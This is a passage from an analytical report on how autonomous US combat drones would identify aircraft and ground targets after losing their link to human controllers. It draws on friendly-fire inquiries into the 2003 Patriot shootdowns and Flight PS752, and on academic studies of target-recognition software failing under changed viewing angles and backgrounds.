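where N is the number of blades and n is the number of turns per second. An engine with 30 blades that turns 150 times a second marks the echo at 4,500 cycles per second. Software can compare that figure with a library of known engines. The radar has to see into the engine, so this works best from the front and poorly against a stealthy aircraft that hides its engine face. It also identifies the engine rather than the aircraft. American F-15s and F-16s, for example, can use the same engine.

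Another method measures the echo along the length of the aircraft. The finest detail a radar can separate is

ΔR = c / (2B)

where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the radar signal. With a bandwidth of 150 megahertz, ΔR is 1 metre. Seen from the nose, a 15-metre fighter then fills about 15 slices and a 40-metre airliner about 40. The pattern changes as either aircraft turns, so the library needs examples from many angles.

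As with the S-300, the type may not reveal whose aircraft it is, since Russia and Ukraine both fly Su-27 fighters.

Flight behaviour helps identify an aircraft. One that climbs steadily along a published airway at 850 km/h is probably an airliner, while one that turns sharply towards a fighter at low altitude probably isn't. But airliners leave their routes to avoid storms, and a damaged friendly aircraft may fly straight home without answering anyone. The best clue is often where the aircraft took off, but a drone that first detects it from 80 km away won't have seen the takeoff.

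A radar aircraft or ground station may have watched the take-off, and other pilots may know that a friendly aircraft is in trouble. But their reports have to arrive over a link, and they go out of date quickly. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 15 km in a minute. If the drone detects two aircraft within 15 km of where a minute-old report placed a friendly one, either could be the friendly aircraft.

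| Evidence | What it can show | Does the drone need its data link? |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | That an aircraft is friendly or civil | No, but it must transmit and carry current codes |
| Radar signature | The type of aircraft or engine | No |
| Flight behaviour | Whether it flies like an airliner or a fighter | Only for what happened before the drone's sensors picked it up |
| Reports from others | Where it came from, and where friends are | Yes |

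A drone without a link may therefore still work out that an aircraft is an Su-27 and that it does not answer, but the drone loses much of the evidence about who operates the aircraft.

Commanders could make up for some of this by keeping every friendly and civil aircraft out of a block of airspace for a set time. The drone would then need only to confirm that it was inside the block and that the time had not run out. Weapons that search for radars or ships have similar limits on time and area, but aircraft can enter a cleared area more quickly. An airliner that strayed from its route could cross a 50 km buffer around the block in three minutes and 20 seconds. Someone would have to warn the drone within that time, so it would still need a link.

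### A promise to keep the operator in command "at all times"

The Air Force has consistently said in public that a human will make the decision to fire. In November 2022 Major General Scott Jobe, then in charge of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, ruled out letting "this robot go out and just start shooting things". TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reports that he ruled this out because the service did not "see a path right now" to a system that would fight effectively and also support American values and the laws of war. His refusal depended on the technology of the time, so it could change as software improves.

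The U.S. Air Force's statement on the July missile test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, has no such qualification. The service promises that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release any weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times".

No radio link can guarantee that last part. If the Air Force is to keep the rest of its promise, a CCA that loses its link must not start a new attack. The statement leaves open whether it should instead fly back towards the fighter, join another pilot, carry on with reconnaissance in silence, or do something else. It also doesn't cover an attack that the pilot ordered a few seconds before the link dropped, or a drone that comes under fire. In 2022 the Air Force told reporters that the programme's requirements were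 classified, and detailed lost-link behaviour is an obvious thing to keep secret.

Flying back would often restore the drone's link to its operator, but it could spoil a shot already under way. An AIM-120 missile can receive updates on the target's position from the aircraft that launched it, and switches on its own radar for the last part of its flight. If the drone turns away too early, it may stop sending updates, leaving the missile to search for the target in the wrong place. An operator who orders a long-range shot therefore has reason to want the drone to keep tracking the target even if their link fails.

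General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, says in the same Air Force statement that the tests show a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The wider those parameters are, the less the pilot decides. An order to fire at any fighter in a block of airspace for the next ten minutes would let the software choose the target. Anduril's account of the July test describes a narrower order, to engage one target.

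The airframe would not prevent the Air Force from moving to the wider kind. Breaking Defense reports that Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software separately from the aircraft. In 2022 Major General Heather Pringle, then head of the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted crews to be able to "code in the morning, fly in the afternoon". As with Taranis, the human decision would then depend on a rule that software engineers could change very quickly.

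### Eight drones and eighty seconds

On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the service connects all its sensors to the pilots who command CCAs. He said the mental load was already overwhelming operators. Trevithick, who reported the speech, writes that the Air Force has not decided how many drones one pilot should control. Past proposals range from three to eight.

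The pilot may have only seconds for each decision. Suppose the drones detect enemy fighters 80 km away and should fire by the time they are 40 km away. If both sides fly at 900 km/h, they close at 1,800 km/h, or half a kilometre per second, which gives the pilot 80 seconds. If three drones each present one target, the pilot has about 27 seconds per decision, and with eight drones, 10 seconds. In the same 80 seconds the pilot also has to fly a fighter, watch for missiles and talk on the radio.

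In ten seconds, a pilot can read a label that identifies an aircraft as hostile, but rarely has time to ask a radar aircraft's crew where the track came from, or to notice that a friendly patrol is due home along the same route. A pilot who approves a shot based on the label alone accepts the software's identification without checking it, much like a drone operator who approves a square drawn around something too distant to see.

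Pilots who fire their own missiles at long range also depend on displays that can be wrong. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 article by Browne, Harp and two other US Air Force officers, describes displays that sometimes show friends as enemies, enemies as friends, and aircraft where the sky is empty. But pilots who have followed a track on their own radar for several minutes have had time to notice whether it behaves oddly. When a drone 50 km away sends a finished identification and requests permission to fire, the pilot has not seen how the track behaved.

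Several drones could improve the identification by looking at the same aircraft from different angles. Suppose each drone wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 20 as hostile. If their errors are independent, three drones will all mislabel the same friendly aircraft only once in 8,000 cases. But if two of them copy the third's label, all three will be wrong once in 20. A display that shows three drones in agreement should therefore also show whether they used different evidence.

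Cropsey wants the pilot's choice to be "largely intuitive", as simple as using a phone. That would make the choice quicker, but a simple display omits information, which may include reasons to doubt an identification. Keeping the display simple for clear cases and having it highlight conflicts, such as a track with a fighter's radar signature and an airliner's flight path, would partly address this.

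The pilot could also approve a whole enemy formation at once, as a specific target group. A single careful decision could then cover eight shots, and the drones could finish the attack even if the link failed. But the approval goes out of date quickly. If friendly fighters are 30 km from the enemy formation and the two groups approach each other at half a kilometre per second, they will mix within a minute. After that, a drone that loses track of its target can't safely assume that any aircraft it finds nearby belongs to the approved group.

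Moving the controller into a nearby cockpit strengthens the radio link, but gives the decision to one of the busiest people in the operation. The Air Force will first control CCAs from the F-22, which has one seat. A second crew member would have more time to decide than a pilot who flies alone, and D'Urso lists the two-seat F-15E and F-15EX among the fighters that the Air Force may add later. A controller on the ground has even more time, and better access to other people's reports.

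### Cockpit, command centre or soldier on the ground

CSIS argues that the best controller depends on the mission. Its study works through three imaginary air campaigns against an equally strong enemy.

CSIS mostly favours having the pilot direct the drones when fighting enemy aircraft. In its example, two F-35s fly with four CCAs each and meet more enemy fighters than expected. The flight leader sends the drones forward to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed jets pull back to regroup. The pilot would choose from missions planners had already prepared, which saves time and needs only a short message.

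CSIS also describes a case where a command centre should take over. Enemy fighters threaten a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away, and the centre redirects the drones to protect it, leaving the F-35s to carry on at greater risk. A flight leader might not know about the threat or be reluctant to give up the drones. But the centre can redirect them only if it has a working long-distance link.

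For attacks on supply routes and depots, CSIS prefers the command centre because staff choose and coordinate those targets in advance. But for patrols that search an area for mobile enemy units, it would again put a nearby pilot in control. When aircraft support troops in battle, a controller on the ground could direct the drones because they know where friendly soldiers are.

These choices suit the problem of lost links fairly well. CSIS gives a distant command centre mostly missions where people can finish checking the target before take-off, so a drone that loses contact can still complete an approved attack. It gives missions against moving targets, where a last-minute check matters most, to someone close by. However, CSIS does not test how well this arrangement would work under heavy jamming. Its scenarios assume that both sides can still support their forces from space and in cyberspace.

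The study also considers one fighter with ten CCAs, a higher ratio than any in Trevithick's account. CSIS expects pilots to cope by delegating more to the drones, and warns that drones that can't respond to changes by themselves would add to an overwhelmed pilot's work. The argument for delegation is convincing for flying, jamming and searching. However, if pilots also delegate target identification, they have time to command more drones but verify less.

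### Should the drones fight alone?

Browne and colleagues set out the case for largely autonomous fighters before arguing against it. Cheap aircraft without pilots can take risks that commanders would not ask of a crew. All the drones are equally skilled, and training a new one means copying its software. The software may also find tactics that no human has thought of. Jobe said in 2022 that an air battle can reach a stage where someone has to risk losing an aircraft, and that he did not want to put an American pilot in that position.

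Lost links add to the case for autonomy. A drone that must not fire without its pilot may be easy for an enemy fighter to shoot down once the link is lost, and if it is slower than the fighter, it can't always escape by turning home. Autonomy may also seem better suited to air combat than to a town, because there are fewer civilians and each aircraft can identify itself by answering a coded signal.

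A cut-off drone allowed to fire back at an aircraft that has just attacked it could kill a friendly pilot. The attack would seem to show hostile intent, but pilots sometimes attack their own side by mistake. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down off Oman, probably after another American fighter hit it, according to people familiar with the first review, quoted in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026).

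Browne and colleagues doubt that autonomous fighters will work in the near term, for three reasons. The first is perception, because software has to build a picture of a battle from incomplete and contradictory reports across hundreds of miles. They argue that experienced pilots can recognise when they don't understand a situation, look for more information and act to reduce the risk. Software can also report low confidence and hold its fire, but this only helps if its confidence estimates are reliable in new conditions.

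The article's second reason is a shortage of data. Recognition software does worse when what it encounters in use differs from its training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift. An air force can't record in peacetime how an enemy will fight, because the enemy hides its tactics and some of its equipment. The third reason is deception. An enemy that learns which features the software relies on can imitate or conceal them, and the article describes AI systems as brittle against even simple attacks of this kind.

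Much of the article's evidence comes from other fields, and some of it is weak. The article cites self-driving cars as a warning and says that companies such as Waymo had not successfully deployed fully autonomous vehicles, but Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Still, robotaxis drive on mapped streets where nobody is trying to fool them, so their success does little to answer the objections about secret enemy tactics and deception.

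Browne and colleagues also reject the idea that keeping drones near a piloted aircraft solves the problem. They argue that more sensors and missiles add little if the drones can't understand the battle around them. This objection seems too strong for a drone that only carries extra missiles. In the July test, the software received a target track and an operator ordered the shot, so the drone did not have to identify the enemy. The objection is much stronger once the link fails and the drone can rely only on its own perception.

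The best-known successes of AI in air combat avoided the perception problem. In DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, software beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated close combat. Browne and colleagues note that the software had perfect information about the opponent's position, speed and direction, which the human did not. It also did not have to identify its opponent, because the simulation contained only one other aircraft.

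DARPA then moved from simulation to real aircraft. Its Air Combat Evolution programme put AI software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, which flew against a crewed F-16 in 2023, again at close range. A later DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, aims at combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, and at models that account for uncertainty. TWZ has since reported that an X-62A with an infrared search-and-track pod autonomously intercepted a T-38 jet playing the enemy. Such a sensor detects heat, so it could help a drone find aircraft without transmitting.

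Moving to longer range makes identification harder. In a dogfight the software mostly has to outfly a known opponent, but beyond visual range it has to decide which of several distant aircraft is an opponent. Intercepting one designated jet does not test this. A more useful trial would put friendly aircraft with faulty transponders, airliners off their usual routes and enemy decoys into the same airspace, cut the drone's link, and count how often it chose to fire at the wrong target.

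## Patriot in 2003 and Flight PS752 in 2020: shooting down the wrong aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly fighters. In January 2020, an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran. These were ground-based air defences, not drones, but investigators examined how their identification checks failed. In the two best-documented cases, the airliner and a British Tornado, one of the two fighters, the missile crews decided to fire with little or no contact with the commanders who might have corrected them.

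### The Tornado that fitted the description of a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

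The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at them. The friend-or-foe system sent its coded signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules of engagement let them fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the inquiry found that they had followed those rules.

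The software identified missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a fighter descending towards its base met them. Investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had also concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.

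The friend-or-foe check failed on both the aircraft and the battery. Coalition aircraft could answer in the encrypted Mode 4 or the simpler, unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 signals, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.

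The software also used the missing reply as one of its criteria for identifying a missile, so the crew couldn't treat it as independent confirmation that the software was right.

Someone with a wider view of the airspace might have noticed the mistake. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that better information would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The poor connection may also have kept the battery from receiving the Mode 1 codes, which would mean the missing equipment weakened two checks. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not because the weapon chose its own target.

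The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited to fire. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A different route home might also have saved it, but the people who wrote the return procedures had not taken the Patriots' positions into account. Aircraft with failed transponders had a separate procedure, but the Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had failed.

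### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The other fighter was a US Navy F/A-18. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* dates the Patriot incidents to March and April 2003, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the Navy pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White. Much less is public about this loss. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, published only a summary of its classified report on Patriot. According to the summary, Patriots fired at two coalition aircraft, one classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second must have been the F/A-18.

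That is a stranger mistake. If one ignores air resistance, a ballistic missile with a range R needs a speed of at least

v = √(g × R)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 150 km, that is about 1.2 km per second, or roughly 4,400 km/h, more than twice the top speed of an F/A-18. An accurate track of the fighter should not have looked like a ballistic missile, so the track itself may have been wrong. The public summary gives no specific cause, and the Board warned that the data were often insufficient to establish one.

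It did identify weaknesses in the whole system. Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Patriot shared too little information with radar aircraft and warships, which could leave a battery "very much alone". In some cases, even the battery's link to its battalion headquarters was weak. Patriot was also designed for heavy missile attacks. It worked largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software.

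In Iraq, nearly everything in the sky was friendly. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few enemy targets among so many friendly aircraft, even very accurate software will raise many false alarms.

Take 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. A system that catches 95 per cent of the hostile ones raises 9.5 true alarms on average. If it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other 990, it also raises 9.9 false ones. The share of its hostile calls that are right is

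9.5 / (9.5 + 9.9) ≈ 49 per cent

So about half of the tracks the software labels hostile are not hostile, although it classifies about 99 per cent of all tracks correctly. In the next table, the software's error rates stay the same and only the mix of tracks changes.

| Hostile tracks among 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of hostile calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |
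| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |

With nine missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties, the same software would raise about 410 false alarms, and only 2 per cent of the objects it labelled hostile would be missiles. The real Patriots did far better, shooting down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Yet the Defense Science Board describes Patriots firing at only eleven targets, including those two aircraft. Because several batteries could detect the same aircraft, the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, enough for even a very rare failure to kill someone.

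A commander therefore learns little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure without an estimate of what else will be in the area. The commander can limit the weapon to firing in areas where more of the aircraft are hostile. A drone might be free to attack deep in enemy airspace but have to lock its weapons on the way home, where most of the aircraft it meets will be friendly. The Board similarly wanted safe corridors through which crewed aircraft could return.

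A second check can also help a lot. If it clears nine out of ten friendly aircraft that the software has flagged as hostile, and one in 20 hostile aircraft, false alarms fall from 9.9 to about 1 and correct alarms from 9.5 to about 9. That makes 90 per cent of the hostile calls right. This assumes that the two checks fail independently, but the Tornado's broken transponder undermined both the software's classification and the crew's check.

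### The airliner that seemed to come from Iraq

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops were using. It expected the United States to strike back, so it put its air defences on high alert and moved mobile missile units into position around Tehran, but it left the airspace over the city open to airliners. One of the units was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries short-range missiles and its own radars.

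Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran's international airport soon after six with 176 people on board. The table uses times from the Iranian investigation and material from *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a review by a team of Canadian government officials.

| Tehran time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | By Iran's account, the Tor moves 100 metres, and its direction system ends up misaligned |
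| 05:55 | After a request to the military, controllers clear PS752 to start its engines |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The Tor's operator detects it |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report the target, but the message does not reach the command centre |
| 06:14:39 | He fires a missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | PS752 crashes, and no one survives |

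The misalignment turned every direction on the operator's display by about 105 degrees. An airliner approaching from the airport in the south-east appeared to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The distance between an object's true position and its displayed position is

d = 2 × R × sin(θ/2)

where R is its distance from the radar and θ is the misalignment. An aircraft 12 km away would appear about 19 km from where it really was.

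The operator mistook PS752 for a cruise missile. The misalignment should not have changed the aircraft's speed or steady climb on his display, and both could have made him doubt that identification, although the Canadian team did not know how precisely this Tor showed altitude. PS752's transponder was working, but the Tor may have been unable to query it because Russian friend-or-foe equipment may use a different frequency band from civil transponders. The vehicle's camera might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Iran has not disclosed whether the operator tried to query the transponder or use the camera.

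His commanders should have known more. The military had taken part in clearing the flight almost 20 minutes before he fired. Nine airliners had left the airport before PS752 that day, four of them after the Tor reportedly moved. The Canadian team argued that the operator had very likely discussed earlier flights with his commanders, who should have noticed that his directions were wrong. This assumes that his radar was on, but Iran says the Tor was on standby until 06:07. The Canadians found that hard to believe on a night of high alert. They are probably right, but they were reasoning from how a well-run air defence would behave, not from the Tor's records.

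An Iranian general suggested that jamming or a clogged network had blocked the operator's call. The Government of Canada found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the emergency had overloaded the communications system or the people handling the messages. If so, a military can lose its links in a crisis, when its crews most need them, even without enemy interference.

The *PS752 Accident Investigation* (Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2020) explains that the rules already barred an operator from firing if he could not reach the command centre and receive an order. The operator waited 20 seconds for an answer and fired anyway. When the target kept flying, he fired again.

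Much of this account comes from Iran's government, which had good reason to blame one man. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, removed wreckage with bulldozers, and later left the military's wider role out of its final report. The Canadian team couldn't confirm that the operator had tried to call. It had classified intelligence but no access to the Tor or its crew, and it worked for a government that had lost 55 citizens. Still, the team found nothing to contradict Iran's account that he had mistaken the airliner for a threat and fired without approval. It objected mainly that Iran treated his errors as the sole cause, even though senior officials had put missile units on high alert beside an open airport.

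Human judgement is a much better safeguard when people have some evidence that does not come from the system they are checking. The operator who shot down PS752 was on the spot, but he relied on a display that was wrong and found nothing to change his mind in the 43 seconds between detecting the aircraft and firing. The American crew who ditched their bomb beside a Serbian church in 1999 had a camera picture that contradicted their orders.

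But the rule would have saved everyone on board if the operator had obeyed it. He only had to hold fire until someone replied, which he could have done without recognising the airliner. Software that locks the weapon until it receives a valid code could enforce such a rule more reliably than an order can. The incident therefore weakens the claim that a person at the controls makes a weapon safe, and strengthens the argument for requiring a working link before an attack.

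If a real cruise missile had been coming, an operator who followed this rule and held his fire might have let it through. A drone that holds its fire against a missile launcher usually just misses a chance to destroy it, though the launcher may go on to shoot down other aircraft.

### From missile crews to aircraft

Like the Patriot and Tor crews, a cut-off drone has only its own sensors and the information it received earlier. But a drone hunting a launcher can circle, look from another angle or come back later, while a battery stays where it is and must deal with whatever flies towards it. The Patriot crew also thought their lives were at risk. A drone has no crew on board, so a commander can order it to wait even if the aircraft may be lost as a result.

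In other ways the drone is worse off. It has less room for large radars and cannot be connected to headquarters by cable. It also has to keep track of its own heading while it moves. If its heading were off by 2 degrees, it would place an aircraft 80 km away almost 3 km from its true position, and could confuse that aircraft with another nearby.

In a third incident in Iraq in 2003, the pilot of an American fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. Fox News reported that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The pilot had good reason to feel threatened, and a drone allowed to return fire could easily make the same mistake.

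Trained operators have also shot down crewed aircraft by mistake in more recent cases. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reported that a Navy investigation found rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

On 2 March 2026, during the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). This at first suggested missiles fired from the ground, but *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*,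 a single pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. CENTCOM had not confirmed this.

The US military has also confirmed that another American aircraft downed the F-16 off Oman on 4 December 2026. It attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026). The pilot ejected.

Pilots also shoot at their own side, including when they have modern equipment. These losses do not show whether software would do better. To find out, researchers would need to know how often pilots met friendly aircraft and correctly held their fire, and then test the software on similar encounters. Even for the Patriots, whose record includes a count of sorties, human errors are hard to separate from machine errors, because the crew that shot down the Tornado acted on the software's classification.

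The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, together with new software, displays and training, and better links to other air defences. More control alone does little good if the operator still sees only the software's label.

### The same fault in every aircraft

The damage Scharre described in his 2016 report on operational risk can grow very quickly when a whole fleet carries the same faulty software.

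Suppose 50 drones, each carrying two missiles, lose their links for four hours, and each meets a civilian truck that looks like a missile launcher every two hours. That makes 100 encounters. If 50 human controllers made the decisions instead, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly attacking each truck, they would make about five mistakes in total. Now suppose the drones decide, and there is a 5 per cent chance that their software has a fault that makes it mistake every such truck for a launcher. Without the fault, it makes no mistakes. The average is also five wrong attacks, but the drones will attack either none of the trucks or all 100.

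Testers could easily miss the fault if no truck of that kind appeared in their trials. In the field, nobody would see what the cut-off drones had hit. If the links worked and a controller noticed the problem within ten minutes, the controller could order all 50 drones to stop when they had met only about four trucks.

Human errors are not fully independent either. The Army taught Patriot crews everywhere to trust the same software, and the Kuwaiti pilot, if the reports are right, made the same mistake three times in one fight. But different people notice different things, and 50 controllers are unlikely to all misjudge every truck.

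The Patriot losses only partly illustrate a repeated software fault. Any battery using the same broad criteria could have mistaken a descending fighter for an anti-radiation missile, but the software put the F/A-18 in a different category, so the two losses probably did not come from exactly the same error. The poor performance of Mode 4 was more clearly common to both.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that humans also kill the wrong people, and that engineers can correct every copy of a program at once. An engineer who narrows the criteria for recognising a missile can send the new version to every battery, whereas a lesson learned by one pilot still has to be taught to the others. Over many years, this could make software considerably safer than people, provided that militaries find and fix the faults.

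The 2003 record is discouraging on that point. Exercises had exposed Mode 4's failings before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix them. Patriot shot down the F/A-18 within weeks of the Tornado, but the British summary came out only in May 2004 and the Board's in January 2005. Engineers can work on a fix before an inquiry is finished, but they still need to know what went wrong. In July 2020 the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran said that military measures had made another such error improbable. It did not describe the measures, so other countries could not check the claim.

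A correction also can't reach an aircraft that has lost its link. Commanders could limit the damage by sending a few drones first and waiting for their reports before launching the rest. Five drones with two missiles each can attack at most ten wrong targets before they have to return.

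## Target-recognition trials: what onboard software can verify

The case for letting a cut-off aircraft attack depends on its software recognising targets well enough. Militaries publish very little about how their systems perform, so most of the evidence comes from academic tests on public image collections, plus a few officials' accounts of trials. In the academic tests, software usually does very well on images like those in its training data, but often does much worse when the angle, distance or background changes.

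### From an image to a label and a score

Automatic target recognition software receives a camera or radar image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. It picks out patches that may contain an object, then uses a neural network to sort each patch into one of a fixed list of types. Engineers train the network beforehand by adjusting it until it labels a large set of example images correctly.

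The network calculates a number z for every type on its list. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Suppose the list has three types, and for one patch the network produces 4 for "missile launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tank". The scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the software labels the object a missile launcher.

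The formula doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.84 means an 84 per cent chance that the object is a launcher. If the network's numbers were always twice as large (here 8, 4 and 2), it would choose the same labels and be right just as often, but the launcher's score would be 0.98. The three scores also add up to 1 when the object isn't on the list, so one of them may still be high if the object is a combine harvester.

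A network is calibrated when its scores match its success rate. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of predictions scored 0.8 that are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Engineers can often get close to calibration by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen using labelled images. The correction is reliable only for images similar to those.

### The Air Force trial of 2021

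In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a trial of an experimental recognition system. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the system performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an angled view. The testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor with a nearly overhead view. This time it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

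Simpson did not give the system's score in the first test, though people sometimes mistake the 90 per cent for it. He also didn't say how many images the testers used, and they changed the sensor and the number of missiles as well as the angle, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell how much each change mattered.

The software is also long out of date, but the trial is a clear example of distribution shift and illustrates a difficulty particular to military software. An air force can't photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every side as easily as a driverless-car company can photograph more pedestrians.

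### A new angle, a new background, a new distance

Radar is an obvious sensor for an aircraft that hunts missile launchers, because it works at night and through cloud. The image depends strongly on how steeply the radar points down. At a steeper angle, for example, a vehicle casts a shorter radar shadow, as *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) notes.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes the largest public test of this kind. The researchers used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian car, bus and truck, in five kinds of place and at four downward angles. They trained ten networks on some of the images and tested them on others. With 40 types, random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

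| Difference between training and test images | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| None (images divided at random) | 96.4% |
| A different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| A different polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Trained at 15° below horizontal, tested at 30° | 63.2% |
| Trained at 15°, tested at 45° | 45.1% |
| Trained at 15°, tested at 60° | 21.3% |
| Trained on open ground, tested in cities, factories and woods | 33.6% |
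| Trained on vehicles facing within one 60° sector, tested on all other headings | 29.0% |

So the networks performed fairly well when the radar changed, but poorly when the aircraft viewed the vehicles from a new direction or the vehicles were in a new place. An aircraft searching for a launcher over unfamiliar country is likely to meet both the new direction and the new place.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used the same images to investigate why. (SAR, or synthetic aperture radar, produces images of this kind.) Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every image, then trained and tested a network on the background alone. The network still identified the vehicle type correctly 63.3 per cent of the time, so the images contained clues unrelated to the vehicle. On an older, widely used dataset of ten military vehicles, the figure was 73.3 per cent.

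Background clues mislead a recognition network in new places. One network scored 96.8 per cent on familiar scenes but 22.8 per cent on new ones. When Shaya removed these clues by blacking out the background, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent.

Shaya also varied the training angles while keeping the amount of training data the same. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

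Another of Shaya's experiments is more worrying for targeting. A military may have pictures of some vehicles from every angle and of others from only one. To imitate this, Shaya gave a network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, and images of 10 others only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network named those 10 correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of those 10 as one of the 30 familiar types. If an air force's library had images of launchers at a steep angle but not of the local grain trucks, its software could mistake the trucks for launchers. Shaya calls such errors "confident", though the experiment counted only labels, not confidence scores.

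An aircraft can measure its viewing angle, which allows a partial remedy. Shaya suggests handing the image to an analyst when that angle is far from any in the library. A cut-off aircraft has no analyst, but it can move to change the angle. At an altitude of 3,000 metres, it looks down at 60 degrees on a vehicle 1.7 km away and at 15 degrees on one 11 km away. So if the library covers only shallow angles, the aircraft can back off and look again.

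Distance causes similar trouble for heat-sensing cameras. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on US Army thermal video of four types of vehicle driving in circles in a desert, filmed from 1 to 2.5 km away. Its average precision, which combines how many targets a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, was 99.6 per cent at those distances but 37.7 per cent at 3 km. A standard detector without their improvements dropped from 99.4 to 26.3 per cent.

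The size of the drop is surprising, because a vehicle looks only about a sixth shorter at 3 km than at 2.5 km. The first score may have been too high, which would explain part of the drop. The Army filmed each vehicle for a minute at each distance by day and again by night, so the training and test images at the familiar distances came from the same short videos, in which neighbouring frames look almost identical.

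The detector's accuracy also varied by vehicle type. At 3 km it found 62 per cent of the T-72 tanks, and 70 per cent of its "T-72" labels were right, compared with only 28 per cent of its "pickup" labels. A commander who knew only the average would not know about this difference.

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a detector also mislabelled some aircraft as drones, causing false alarms. It performed worst against urban backgrounds and buildings.

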